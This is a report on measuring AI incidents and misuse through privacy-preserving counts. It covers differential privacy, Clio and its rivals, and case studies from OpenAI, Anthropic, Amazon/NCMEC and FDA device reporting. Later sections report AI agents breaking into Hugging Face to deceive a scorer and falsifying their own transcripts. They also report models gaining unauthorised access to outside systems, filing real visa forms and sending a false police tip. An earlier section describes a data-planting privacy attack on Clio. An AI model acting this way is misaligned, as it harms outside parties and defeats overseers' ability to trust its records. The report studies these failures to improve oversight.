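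The standard deviation of Laplace noise is 1.4 times its scale, and the scale is 1 when ε is 1 and each person can add only one flag. A cell of 109 would then appear as a number between 106 and 112 about 95% of the time. If one person can add up to 100 flags, the standard deviation rises to 141 and the cell is unreadable. The number of cells matters less than the number of flags per person. According to *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applying a private method separately to groups with no records in common gives the same guarantee as applying it to one group. A company could therefore publish all 1,000 cells of a table, with noise added to each, without weakening the guarantee if each person appears in only one cell.

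Daily tables are much harder to protect, because anyone who appears in many of them gives an attacker many chances to average out the noise. Liu and colleagues state the rule known as basic composition, under which the ε values of successive releases add up. To stay within a total ε of 1 for a year, a company must publish each day's table with an ε of 1/365, so the noise is 365 times as large:

| Flags one person can add per day | Noise in a single table (standard deviation) | Noise in each daily table for a year |
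| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 516 |
| 100 | 141 | 51,600 |

Noise of 516 would hide a cell count of 109 and make the published figure negative on about 37% of days. A jump of 9,000 would still be obvious.

But the fraud ring in the earlier example had only 200 accounts. If the company counted each account at most once a day, the ring's 9,000 flags would shrink to 200 at most, and the noise would hide them. If it counted up to 50 flags per account, the noise would rise to about 25,800 and hide all 9,000. The jump would stand out only if the ring used about 10,000 accounts for one request each.

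The company could reduce the noise by switching to weekly tables. These would need a standard deviation of only 74, and the usual cell would grow to several hundred, but a campaign could be a week old before anyone saw it. The company could also draw the noise from a bell curve and use the tighter accounting that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) use in *SHIP*. Daily tables for a year would then need a standard deviation of about 100 if the company accepted a δ of one in a million.

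The company could also promise to hide single conversations instead of people. Each conversation appears in only one day's table, so the daily noise could stay at 1.4 all year. But the promise would barely protect someone who talked to the chatbot about their depression every day, because their 365 conversations together would have an ε of 365.

### Adding counts without seeing them

Noise protects a published total, but somebody still has to add up the true figures. With secure aggregation, servers can add encrypted or split values without seeing any of the originals. Suppose three AI companies each have 139 fraud flags in the same cell, and each splits its count into two parts for two separate servers:

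| Company | True count | Part for server 1 | Part for server 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 139 | 7,412 | −7,273 |
| B | 139 | −2,050 | 2,189 |
| C | 139 | 618 | −479 |
| Total | 417 | 5,980 | −5,563 |

Each server adds the parts it received and publishes only the sum. The two sums add up to 417, the true total. In real systems, the parts are random numbers from a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, so one part alone reveals nothing about the count. The method fails if the servers' operators share what they receive.

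Secure aggregation doesn't make the total safe to publish. If the only flag at all three companies was Anna's, the total would be one, so the companies would still need to add noise or set a minimum count for publication. Secure aggregation would also hide which company had the most abuse from the regulator as well as from competitors, and it would be hard to spot a company that had submitted a false figure.

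Google uses a related approach, federated analytics, for phones. Raw data stays on people's devices, and engineers receive only aggregated results, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* suggests using private analytics to measure an AI feature's real-world error rate, which is similar to counting incidents.

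### Clio and an attack on a copy of it

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its chatbot without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of protection. Two are instructions to omit private details, one for summarising conversations and one for describing groups. Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

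Clio does not use differential privacy, because Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to detailed text. They relied on tests instead. On 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions, though an ordinary audit can't show what a determined attacker might extract.

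Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested how well Clio protects privacy, using a local copy. They placed synthetic medical chats among 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and tried to learn each patient's disease from Clio's descriptions. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. When the copy ran on Anthropic's models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 of 100 patients, compared with 22 when guessing without Clio's output.

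The attacker could also tell which of its answers were reliable. When allowed to decline to answer, it named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. With the Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not written for, it answered for 65 patients and was right 98% of the time.

More data made the attack harder but did not stop it. In a test with Anthropic's models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could expose 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Across four families of models, 163 descriptions revealed a patient's disease, and the model that checks for privacy flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, partly because an age, a gender or a symptom seems harmless alone. Tables of counts have the same weakness, since each column may look harmless until someone combines it with the others.

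Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers this kind of attack impractical against the real system. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's question or dates, and enough of them would have to be randomly sampled. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would probably not be in it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that some malicious actors may already operate on that scale, and that outside researchers, who have begun to use the system, could know a study's design in advance.

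Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the descriptions it planned to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The result is reassuring about what an outsider can learn from the descriptions, but the audit excluded attackers who plant conversations. The attack paper is also limited, because it used synthetic patients and one of its three researchers works at Google and helped develop Urania, a competing system.

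Clio leaked information through its written descriptions, which a table of fixed categories wouldn't have. Annamalai and colleagues note that, for this reason, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use should be harder to attack. It sorts conversations into predefined labels and publishes only results covering at least 100 users. They argue that an attacker could still add enough accounts to bring a rare combination of labels up to the 100-user minimum, but they did not test this.

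Fixed categories are also better for counting. Anthropic warns that two runs of its system on the same data produce different open-ended groups, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. It finds the open-ended groups useful for showing what each category contains.

### Systems with a mathematical guarantee

Liu and colleagues designed Urania, Google's counterpart to Clio, around differential privacy. Urania groups conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. It picks keywords for each remaining group from a prepared list, using noisy counts of how often each keyword applies. The model that writes the group's description receives only these keywords, not the conversations.

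Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public set of about a million chatbot conversations, and compared it with a simplified Clio. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The totals below add up the ε values of Urania's separate steps:

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
| --- | --- |
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

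Urania therefore lost most of the topics well before reaching an ε of 1. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and some descriptions became too vague to use. A conversation where someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A regulator could miss a new type of fraud in the same way.

Their leakage test is weak evidence that Urania leaks less than the simplified Clio. They ran each system repeatedly on 100 synthetic conversations. In half the runs, one conversation was about a sensitive medical matter, and they tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against Urania with an ε of 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, and the attack barely worked against either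 system.

The stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues gives a clearer comparison. With Anthropic's models, the attacker answered correctly every time against Clio, 65% of the time against Urania with an ε of 50, and 48% with an ε of 25. The mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless at such large values, but the noise still made the attacker's answers unreliable. But with Qwen models and an ε of 50, every answer was right. Urania's guarantee also covers only single conversations, and its designers describe protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

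Chen and colleagues started from the questions an analyst wants to answer. Their system, SHIP, sorts conversations into categories and subcategories and publishes a synthetic table. The rows don't describe real conversations, but combinations of categories appear about as often as in the real data. This is closer to an incident report than Urania's descriptions are, and it was much more accurate in their tests:

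| Data and ε | Questions answered correctly with Urania | With SHIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, ε = 1 | 6% | 63% |
| WildChat, ε = 10 | 7% | 59% |
| Synthetic chats, ε = 1 | 3% | 71% |
| Synthetic chats, ε = 10 | 23% | 67% |

The comparison favours SHIP because it was built for this task, while Urania was built for open-ended exploration. SHIP did no better with an ε of 10 than with an ε of 1, so noise was probably not its main source of error. Mistakes in sorting the conversations may matter more, as they do in any count that depends on a classifier.

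SHIP can still miss rare categories. It accepts a new category from the data only if the noisy count passes a threshold, so that one person's conversation can't create a category. If the noise had a standard deviation of 50 and δ were one in a million, the threshold would be about 239, and a new scam that appeared in 100 conversations would almost certainly go unnoticed. SHIP partly makes up for this by asking a language model to suggest categories that may be missing. A regulator's list of categories would do the same for known kinds of abuse.

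Google used Urania on real data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of AI image generation and editing. The paper states that the summaries won't contain personal information even if the keywords do. That is a stronger claim than differential privacy supports, because differential privacy only limits how much one conversation can change the result, and the strength of that limit depends on the chosen ε.

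### What the company still sees

All these systems have to process what people wrote before they can count anything. Google's work on "provably private insights" goes furthest in limiting who can see that text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which phones encrypt their data before sending it to trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data. A language model sorts the text there, and the system adds noise before releasing totals. Tandon (2026) says in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* that outsiders can verify the process.

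This is still slow. According to Google's slides for the same talk, published by USENIX, a computing association, the system runs a small model on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. A company with 100 million conversations a day would need about 1,000 batches a day. But the slides give an ε of 1 per user for discovering categories, a much stronger privacy guarantee than in Urania's tests.

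*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system Google developed for AI features that run on people's phones. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers normally receives users' conversations in order to respond. Reporting only counts can keep those conversations from a regulator, the public or anyone who steals the report, but not from the company.

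Companies can restrict their own staff's access to user data. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. But some uses require linking results back to the people involved. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic could not have done from group descriptions alone.

Restricting what staff can read also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. It reported that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Reviewing a sample of flags would catch many of these errors but would reduce users' privacy. In the earlier example, about 917 of the 1,000 conversations that reviewers read came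 from users who had done nothing wrong.

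## Figures and cases from deployed AI systems

Some AI companies already publish statistics about private conversations with their products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. These figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
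| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure in the first row covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap because one person can show signs of several problems, so adding them would not give the number of people at risk.

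OpenAI's post gives percentages but not the number of users. An article by the Australian Psychological Society puts that number at more than 800 million a week, which makes 0.15% about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Readers can't turn these weekly figures into yearly ones because they don't know how many people are counted in more than one week. The yearly total for people showing signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

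OpenAI finds these users with a system that flags conversations, using detailed written guides to what counts as a sign. The company acknowledges that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. The post doesn't give the false-positive rate or the share of cases missed, and either could change the estimates a great deal. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users who showed no such signs, it would add about 400,000 people a week, equal to a third of the suicide estimate and more than two-thirds of the estimate for psychosis or mania.

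OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that later ones may not be comparable, because its tools will change.

### Distress and bad answers

Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and gets a good answer has not been involved in an AI incident. A bad answer might be one, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of bad answers. It gives several measures of how much an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced them:

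| Area | Fall in bad answers to real users | Fall according to clinicians | Good answers in automated tests, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The measures differ partly because the first and third compare the update with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT had mishandled almost three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis.

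Nobody can calculate the number of bad answers from a 65% fall without knowing the starting rate. A starting rate of 10% would leave 3.5% of answers bad, while a starting rate of 1% would leave 0.35%. The definition of a bad answer is also uncertain, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Two companies with equally good chatbots could report quite different totals because they hired different clinicians.

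Outsiders can test ChatGPT with their own questions and judge its answers, but they can't check how many users show signs of distress, because they have neither the conversations nor the flags. The Australian Psychological Society's article mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. One such death would not visibly change a figure of 0.15%, and only the conversation could show what part the chatbot had played.

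### Misuse reports and searches of test records

Anthropic has published descriptions of people misusing Claude. Between December 2025 and August 2026, its researchers found misuse by spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda, according to the radio station WDBO. Someone also asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Other companies can learn from such descriptions what to look for, but not how common the misuse is. Counting banned accounts wouldn't show that either, since a single fraud ring can hold 200 accounts.

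Anthropic has been more precise about its own models' behaviour in security tests, and its figures show how much a count depends on what a company searches. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates their failures, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some transcripts. It then found a fourth incident, from January.

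Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company next widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last gives one per 120 million. Neither is a good estimate of how often Claude breaks into other people's systems. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a faulty set-up had left it connected. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work, so including them made the rate much lower even though those tests were no safer.

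The wider search is still reassuring, because it covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts without finding another case of that severity. But it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. Sharing the transcripts of the four known incidents with METR would let METR check Anthropic's account of them, but it wouldn't show whether Claude had missed another incident.

Child-safety reports are a different kind of figure, because an outside body receives them one by one. In the United States, technology companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a tipline for this purpose. OpenAI filed 75,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, who cites The New York Times. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

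| Figure | Unit | Denominator | How the company found the cases | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning | A user in one week | All users active that week | A system based on OpenAI's written guides | ChatGPT's answers to test questions, but not the flags |
| Anthropic: four cases of unauthorised access | An incident | 481 million transcripts | A search for signs of internet access, then review by Claude | The four known cases, if METR has the transcripts |
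| OpenAI: 75,000 child-safety reports | A report | None | Not stated with the total | NCMEC can examine each report, but the public sees only the total |

Amazon's reports in the same six months show that a total like the last of these figures can mean very little. The figure may still look the most solid, since each report concerns a particular item and goes to an independent organisation.

### Amazon's 380,000 reports

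In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The Times ran the article under a headline about AI-generated images of child abuse "flooding the internet", and other news outlets repeated the claim for months. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

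On 29 January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that Amazon's reports had come from scans of material gathered to train its AI models. The company removed what it found before training. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its scans had matched files against a database of known abuse images, which showed real victims.

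These scans compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. Some hashes stay similar when somebody crops or resizes a picture, so a company can look for near matches and decide how close they must be. Amazon said it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. As with classifiers for rare abuse, even a tiny error rate can produce many wrong matches in a large search.

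Many of Amazon's reports may therefore have involved no abuse material. Amazon did not say how many, and Pfefferkorn thinks staff probably did not review the matches before the company reported them.

The misunderstanding began with a checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form. According to the form's technical documentation, a company should tick "Generative AI" when it believes that a file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies also ticked it in other situations:

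- a user had typed a request for abuse images, and there was no image at all;
- a user had uploaded a known abuse image as part of a request to an AI system;
- a company had found a known image in its training data.

A company could explain what it meant in a free-text field, but one filing thousands of automated reports a day may leave the field blank. When NCMEC added up the ticked boxes, it counted a written request, an old photograph and a newly generated image each as one AI-related report.

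### Why NCMEC could not act on them

Amazon filed individual reports, and the totals came later, when NCMEC released its figures. But each report contained so little that it was hardly more useful than a count. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file, its hash, or an explanation of where or how Amazon had found the match.

Investigators might need to know which website hosted an image or who posted it to rescue a child or find an abuser. Child-safety officials told Bloomberg that Amazon had not said where the material came from. Without the file or its hash, NCMEC also could not check whether a match was genuine or whether different reports concerned the same image.

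The number of reports mostly reflected how hard Amazon was searching. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, or about 84 a day, and averaged more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Known abuse images had not become 25 times as common on the internet in that time. A company that trained a model on the same data without scanning it would have filed no reports and looked safer than Amazon. Pfefferkorn points out that the public total made Amazon's AI products look unusually prone to generating abuse images, although the company was trying to keep such images out of its models.

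### Who was at fault

Pfefferkorn, who had studied AI-generated abuse material with colleagues before the figures came out, blames both organisations. NCMEC designs the form and had told the researchers in February 2025 that companies used the checkbox to mean different things, but it let its figures circulate for six months without breaking them down or explaining them. Pfefferkorn wanted the form to record exactly what role AI played, and asked whether NCMEC had ever pressed Amazon about the sudden increase.

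Amazon could have prevented the confusion by explaining in a few sentences that it was scanning training data, that its threshold was loose and that, as far as it could tell, none of the matches was AI-generated. But NCMEC said it learned about the false positives only the week before it replied to Pfefferkorn on 30 January 2026. Pfefferkorn accuses Amazon of knowingly flooding the tipline with reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst", and asks why it gave journalists information it had apparently not given NCMEC.

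NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of modernising its systems over several years, partly to allow more detailed reports. It added that what goes into a report is almost entirely up to the companies, which "choose not to give detail", so a better form can't make them include more.

NCMEC is right that a new form alone would not have made Amazon's reports useful to investigators. But a simpler step could have prevented the public misunderstanding. Before releasing the total, NCMEC could have asked Amazon what the reports were, or warned that it did not know.

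Pfefferkorn goes further and concludes that AI-generated abuse material was never increasing massively. The figures are not enough to confirm or refute this. Without Amazon, NCMEC still received about 105,000 marked reports in six months, more than the 67,000 it had received from all companies in 2024. NCMEC's tipline director told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 75,000. Some of this growth may be in AI-generated images, and some may come from more companies scanning or ticking the box, but nobody can tell from the ticked boxes how much each contributed.

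A table like the fictional Example AI record could have prevented the main error. Using only what Amazon later disclosed, it might have looked like this:

```
reporter:           Amazon AI Services
period:             January to June 2025
where found:        data gathered for training
detection method:   match to known images, loose threshold
files examined:     not disclosed
matches reported:   380,000
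matches reviewed:   not disclosed
AI-generated:       0
```

A journalist who read this would not have written about a flood of AI-generated images, and the missing entries would have prompted obvious questions. The public would have learned more from this one table than from more than 380,000 individual reports. To identify victims, which is the tipline's purpose, NCMEC still needed individual reports with the file and its source.

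### The breach of Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not know about it for about a week. The company's technical report lists what it knew at each stage, as summarised by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and by The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The last column adds what a daily count of attacks on other companies would have shown about this one if OpenAI had reported honestly each evening:

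| Date in 2026 | Event | Daily count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees models reaching the open internet from their test environment | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents using an improvised message board | 0 |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | 0 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether its own data is affected | 0 |
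| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 1 |

The daily count would have wrongly stayed at zero throughout the attack and reached one only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. An individual incident report would have come no sooner, because OpenAI could not have reported what its agents had done before discovering it.

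A table that included the agents' outside connections could have shown a problem in late May. Their test environment was supposed to have no open access to the internet, so the expected number was zero. A company can count these connections without a classifier, and any number above zero needs an explanation, just as an unfamiliar server in a DMARC report does.

Messages between agents were another measurable sign. OpenAI found that unintended communication between them "rose sharply over the course of training", according to Forlini, and daily counts show a rising trend well. This trend would have been harder to interpret, though, because OpenAI also trains its agents to communicate with one another, so somebody would have had to decide which messages were unintended.

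Someone also has to act on a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, and the alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation. A regulator that received a count of one for that day might also have ignored it, particularly if other companies were reporting similar numbers. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies.

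### What investigators learned from the agents' reasoning

After the breach, The Decoder said the agents had aimed to steal the answers to a security test. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later reached a different conclusion by reading what the agents had written while they worked.

OpenAI had given the agents software to break into, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, found one another and within hours had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They then anticipated that the automated scorer might check how they had obtained the answer and fail them, although OpenAI had never switched that check on. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and then deceive it.

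A count of one attack, or of 700 agents, leaves out the cause, which determines what a developer should fix. If the agents had attacked to steal answers, securing the answers better might have been enough. But they already had the answers, so OpenAI would do better to remove impossible tasks and train models not to cheat when they get stuck. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found a cause in its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

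The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". A regulator would probably treat knowingly joining an attack very differently from a software fault that sent traffic to the wrong address, although each could appear in a table as one unauthorised connection.

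Some agents tampered with the records an automatic count would depend on. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues add in their shorter summary that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But a company that counted forbidden commands from such transcripts could undercount them.

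The figure of 96 also shows the weaknesses of counting. It came from a classifier that missed several cases, including tampering by the agent that had set up the message board. The investigators estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their transcripts under a strict definition, and about 50% under a looser one.

This kind of investigation is expensive and depends on the company's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, because there was far too much material to read without AI help. OpenAI set the dates they could study and excluded some important questions, such as whether its safeguards had worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they write that the report discloses any removals important to their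 conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Companies could then count incidents from the log and use the investigations to explain the most serious ones.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's visa incident did much less harm, but it could look worse in a table. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

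One application dates from May 2026 and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had spotted each one immediately, a monthly table would have looked like this:

| Month | Unauthorised forms submitted | Attacks on other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 1 | 0 |
| June | 0 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 0 |
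| August | 19 | 0 |

The jump from 1 to 19 would have shown that the first application was not a one-off, and an engineer who looked into it might have found the practice page that failed to load. But without the number of attempts, the table can't show whether the model had become more likely to submit real forms or Anthropic had run the same faulty test more often.

Twenty applications also look more alarming than one attack on Hugging Face when both are listed under "incidents". A regulator could separate them by severity, but only after somebody had established what happened. The 20 forms were harmless because they were incomplete and the department hadn't processed them. A count made on the day of submission could not have shown that they were harmless.

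Whether an event counts as a "control incident" depends partly on its cause. Voluntary guidance that US federal agencies published in October 2026 defines the term as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the definition.

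Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents it disclosed that October into four categories: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a restriction that protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a model's web access. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

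Categories with counts would suit that kind of public disclosure, provided that the affected organisations received the details privately. The State Department would need the dates and contents of the forms to find the 20 applications in its records, because the count alone would not distinguish them from applications by real people. With those details, it could search its records much as a bank can compare a DMARC report with its list of servers.

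Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A daily table would have shown no such incident for about two months. Even after a correction, the police would have needed the individual report to know which tip to disregard.

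## Whether counts reduce under-reporting: evidence from other industries

An AI company that reports incidents to a regulator is describing its own failures, so, unlike a mail receiver, it has a reason to leave some out.

Supporters of counts can answer that a number is easier to disclose than a written account, which a company would have to draft, clear with lawyers and perhaps see quoted in a newspaper. But a missing case is also harder to notice in a total. When a company has to report each incident, a regulator that hears from a victim can check whether the company reported that case, whereas nobody outside the company can tell whether a total of 210 includes it.

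### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose a company reports an incident only when hiding it would cost more, on average, than disclosing it:

`p × F > C`

Here p is the chance that somebody catches the omission, F is the penalty if they do, and C is the cost of disclosure, including staff time, bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit. The figures below are invented, with a penalty of 40 throughout:

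| What the company must send | C | p | p × F | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reports | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | Conceals |
| Counts alone | 3 | 0.05 | 2 | Conceals |
| Counts, with audits | 3 | 0.2 | 8 | Reports |

Counts cut the cost of disclosure by 70%, but they also cut the chance of getting caught by 75%, so the company still conceals incidents. A regulator could instead raise the penalty, which would have to exceed 50 to get individual reports and 60 to get counts. On these figures, switching to counts alone makes concealment slightly harder to deter.

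Auditors must raise the chance of detection above 25% to change the company's decision about individual reports, but only above 7.5% for counts. The regulator can also reduce C. If fear of a fine accounts for 5 of the 10 units in an individual report's cost, a promise not to fine companies for what they report would cut that cost to 5, and the company would file individual reports without any audit.

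The result depends on the figures. If the company lost 1 instead of 3 by reporting counts, it would report them without audits. The model also applies only to incidents the company knows about. A heavy penalty for concealment may discourage a company from looking for misuse, because a company that never looks has no known incidents to conceal.

### Medical devices: spreadsheets the public could not see

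The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, usually within 30 days, and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In the programme's early days, about 15 reviewers received thousands of injury and malfunction reports each month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, found reading them one by one "mind-numbing" and proposed a shortcut, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

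A shortcut called alternative summary reporting let a manufacturer send the FDA a periodic spreadsheet of well-known problems with a particular device. Shuren, who headed the FDA's device division, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 exemptions allowing this between 1997 and 2019.

According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the spreadsheets listed each event on its own line, with fields for the date, the model, a code for the problem and whether it was an injury or a malfunction. They did not describe what had happened, and they were not included in MAUDE. The FDA began to require a public companion report with the total number of events only in 2017.

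In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. That year, nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the spreadsheets. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, told KFF Health News he had never heard of the programme. A consultant to device companies said the secrecy could also help sales, because a sales representative could show a doctor only the public reports.

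The same thing happened with breast implants. Hoyer (2018), in *Breast implant injuries hidden as patients' questions mount*, found about 200 public complaints a year from 2008 to 2015. In mid-2017, after a lawyer noticed that clients' cases were missing from the data, the FDA told manufacturers to go back and file individual reports. More than 4,000 injury reports arrived in the second half of that year, and another 8,000 in the first half of 2018. A patient who followed only the public figures would have thought the implants had suddenly become dangerous.

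KFF Health News exposed the scale of the programme in March 2019. The FDA ended it that June and released more than six million records.

The companies told the regulator about their failures in summary reports, filing about 481,000 in 2017 alone, so in the model's terms they reported. The information failed to get from the regulator to everyone else. We can't tell from these figures how many events the companies would have concealed if they had had to describe each one, because the law required a report in either format and there was no comparison group.

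The FDA also did less with the numbers than one might hope. S. Lori Brown, then a researcher at the agency, reported in 2004 that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months of their exemption. The FDA says that summaries let it review known problems efficiently and act when necessary. Yet it began a review of stapler safety soon after the 2019 article, and tightened its oversight of the devices in 2021. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity prompted the FDA to act when the summaries had not.

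### Events in the wrong file

Some manufacturers' spreadsheets included events that didn't belong there. Manufacturers had to report deaths to MAUDE individually, except for certain deaths involving older heart valves. Medical Device Network reports that the released files contained 176 deaths, of which 59 were ineligible, and that manufacturers appeared to have revised only eight of those 59 in later reports.

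The other 51 may be less alarming than they look, because the FDA's standard practice was to demand an individual report for an ineligible event, and that report would be in MAUDE, not in the spreadsheet. The agency also revoked some exemptions after manufacturers kept making the same mistake. The files don't show whether anyone misfiled a death on purpose.

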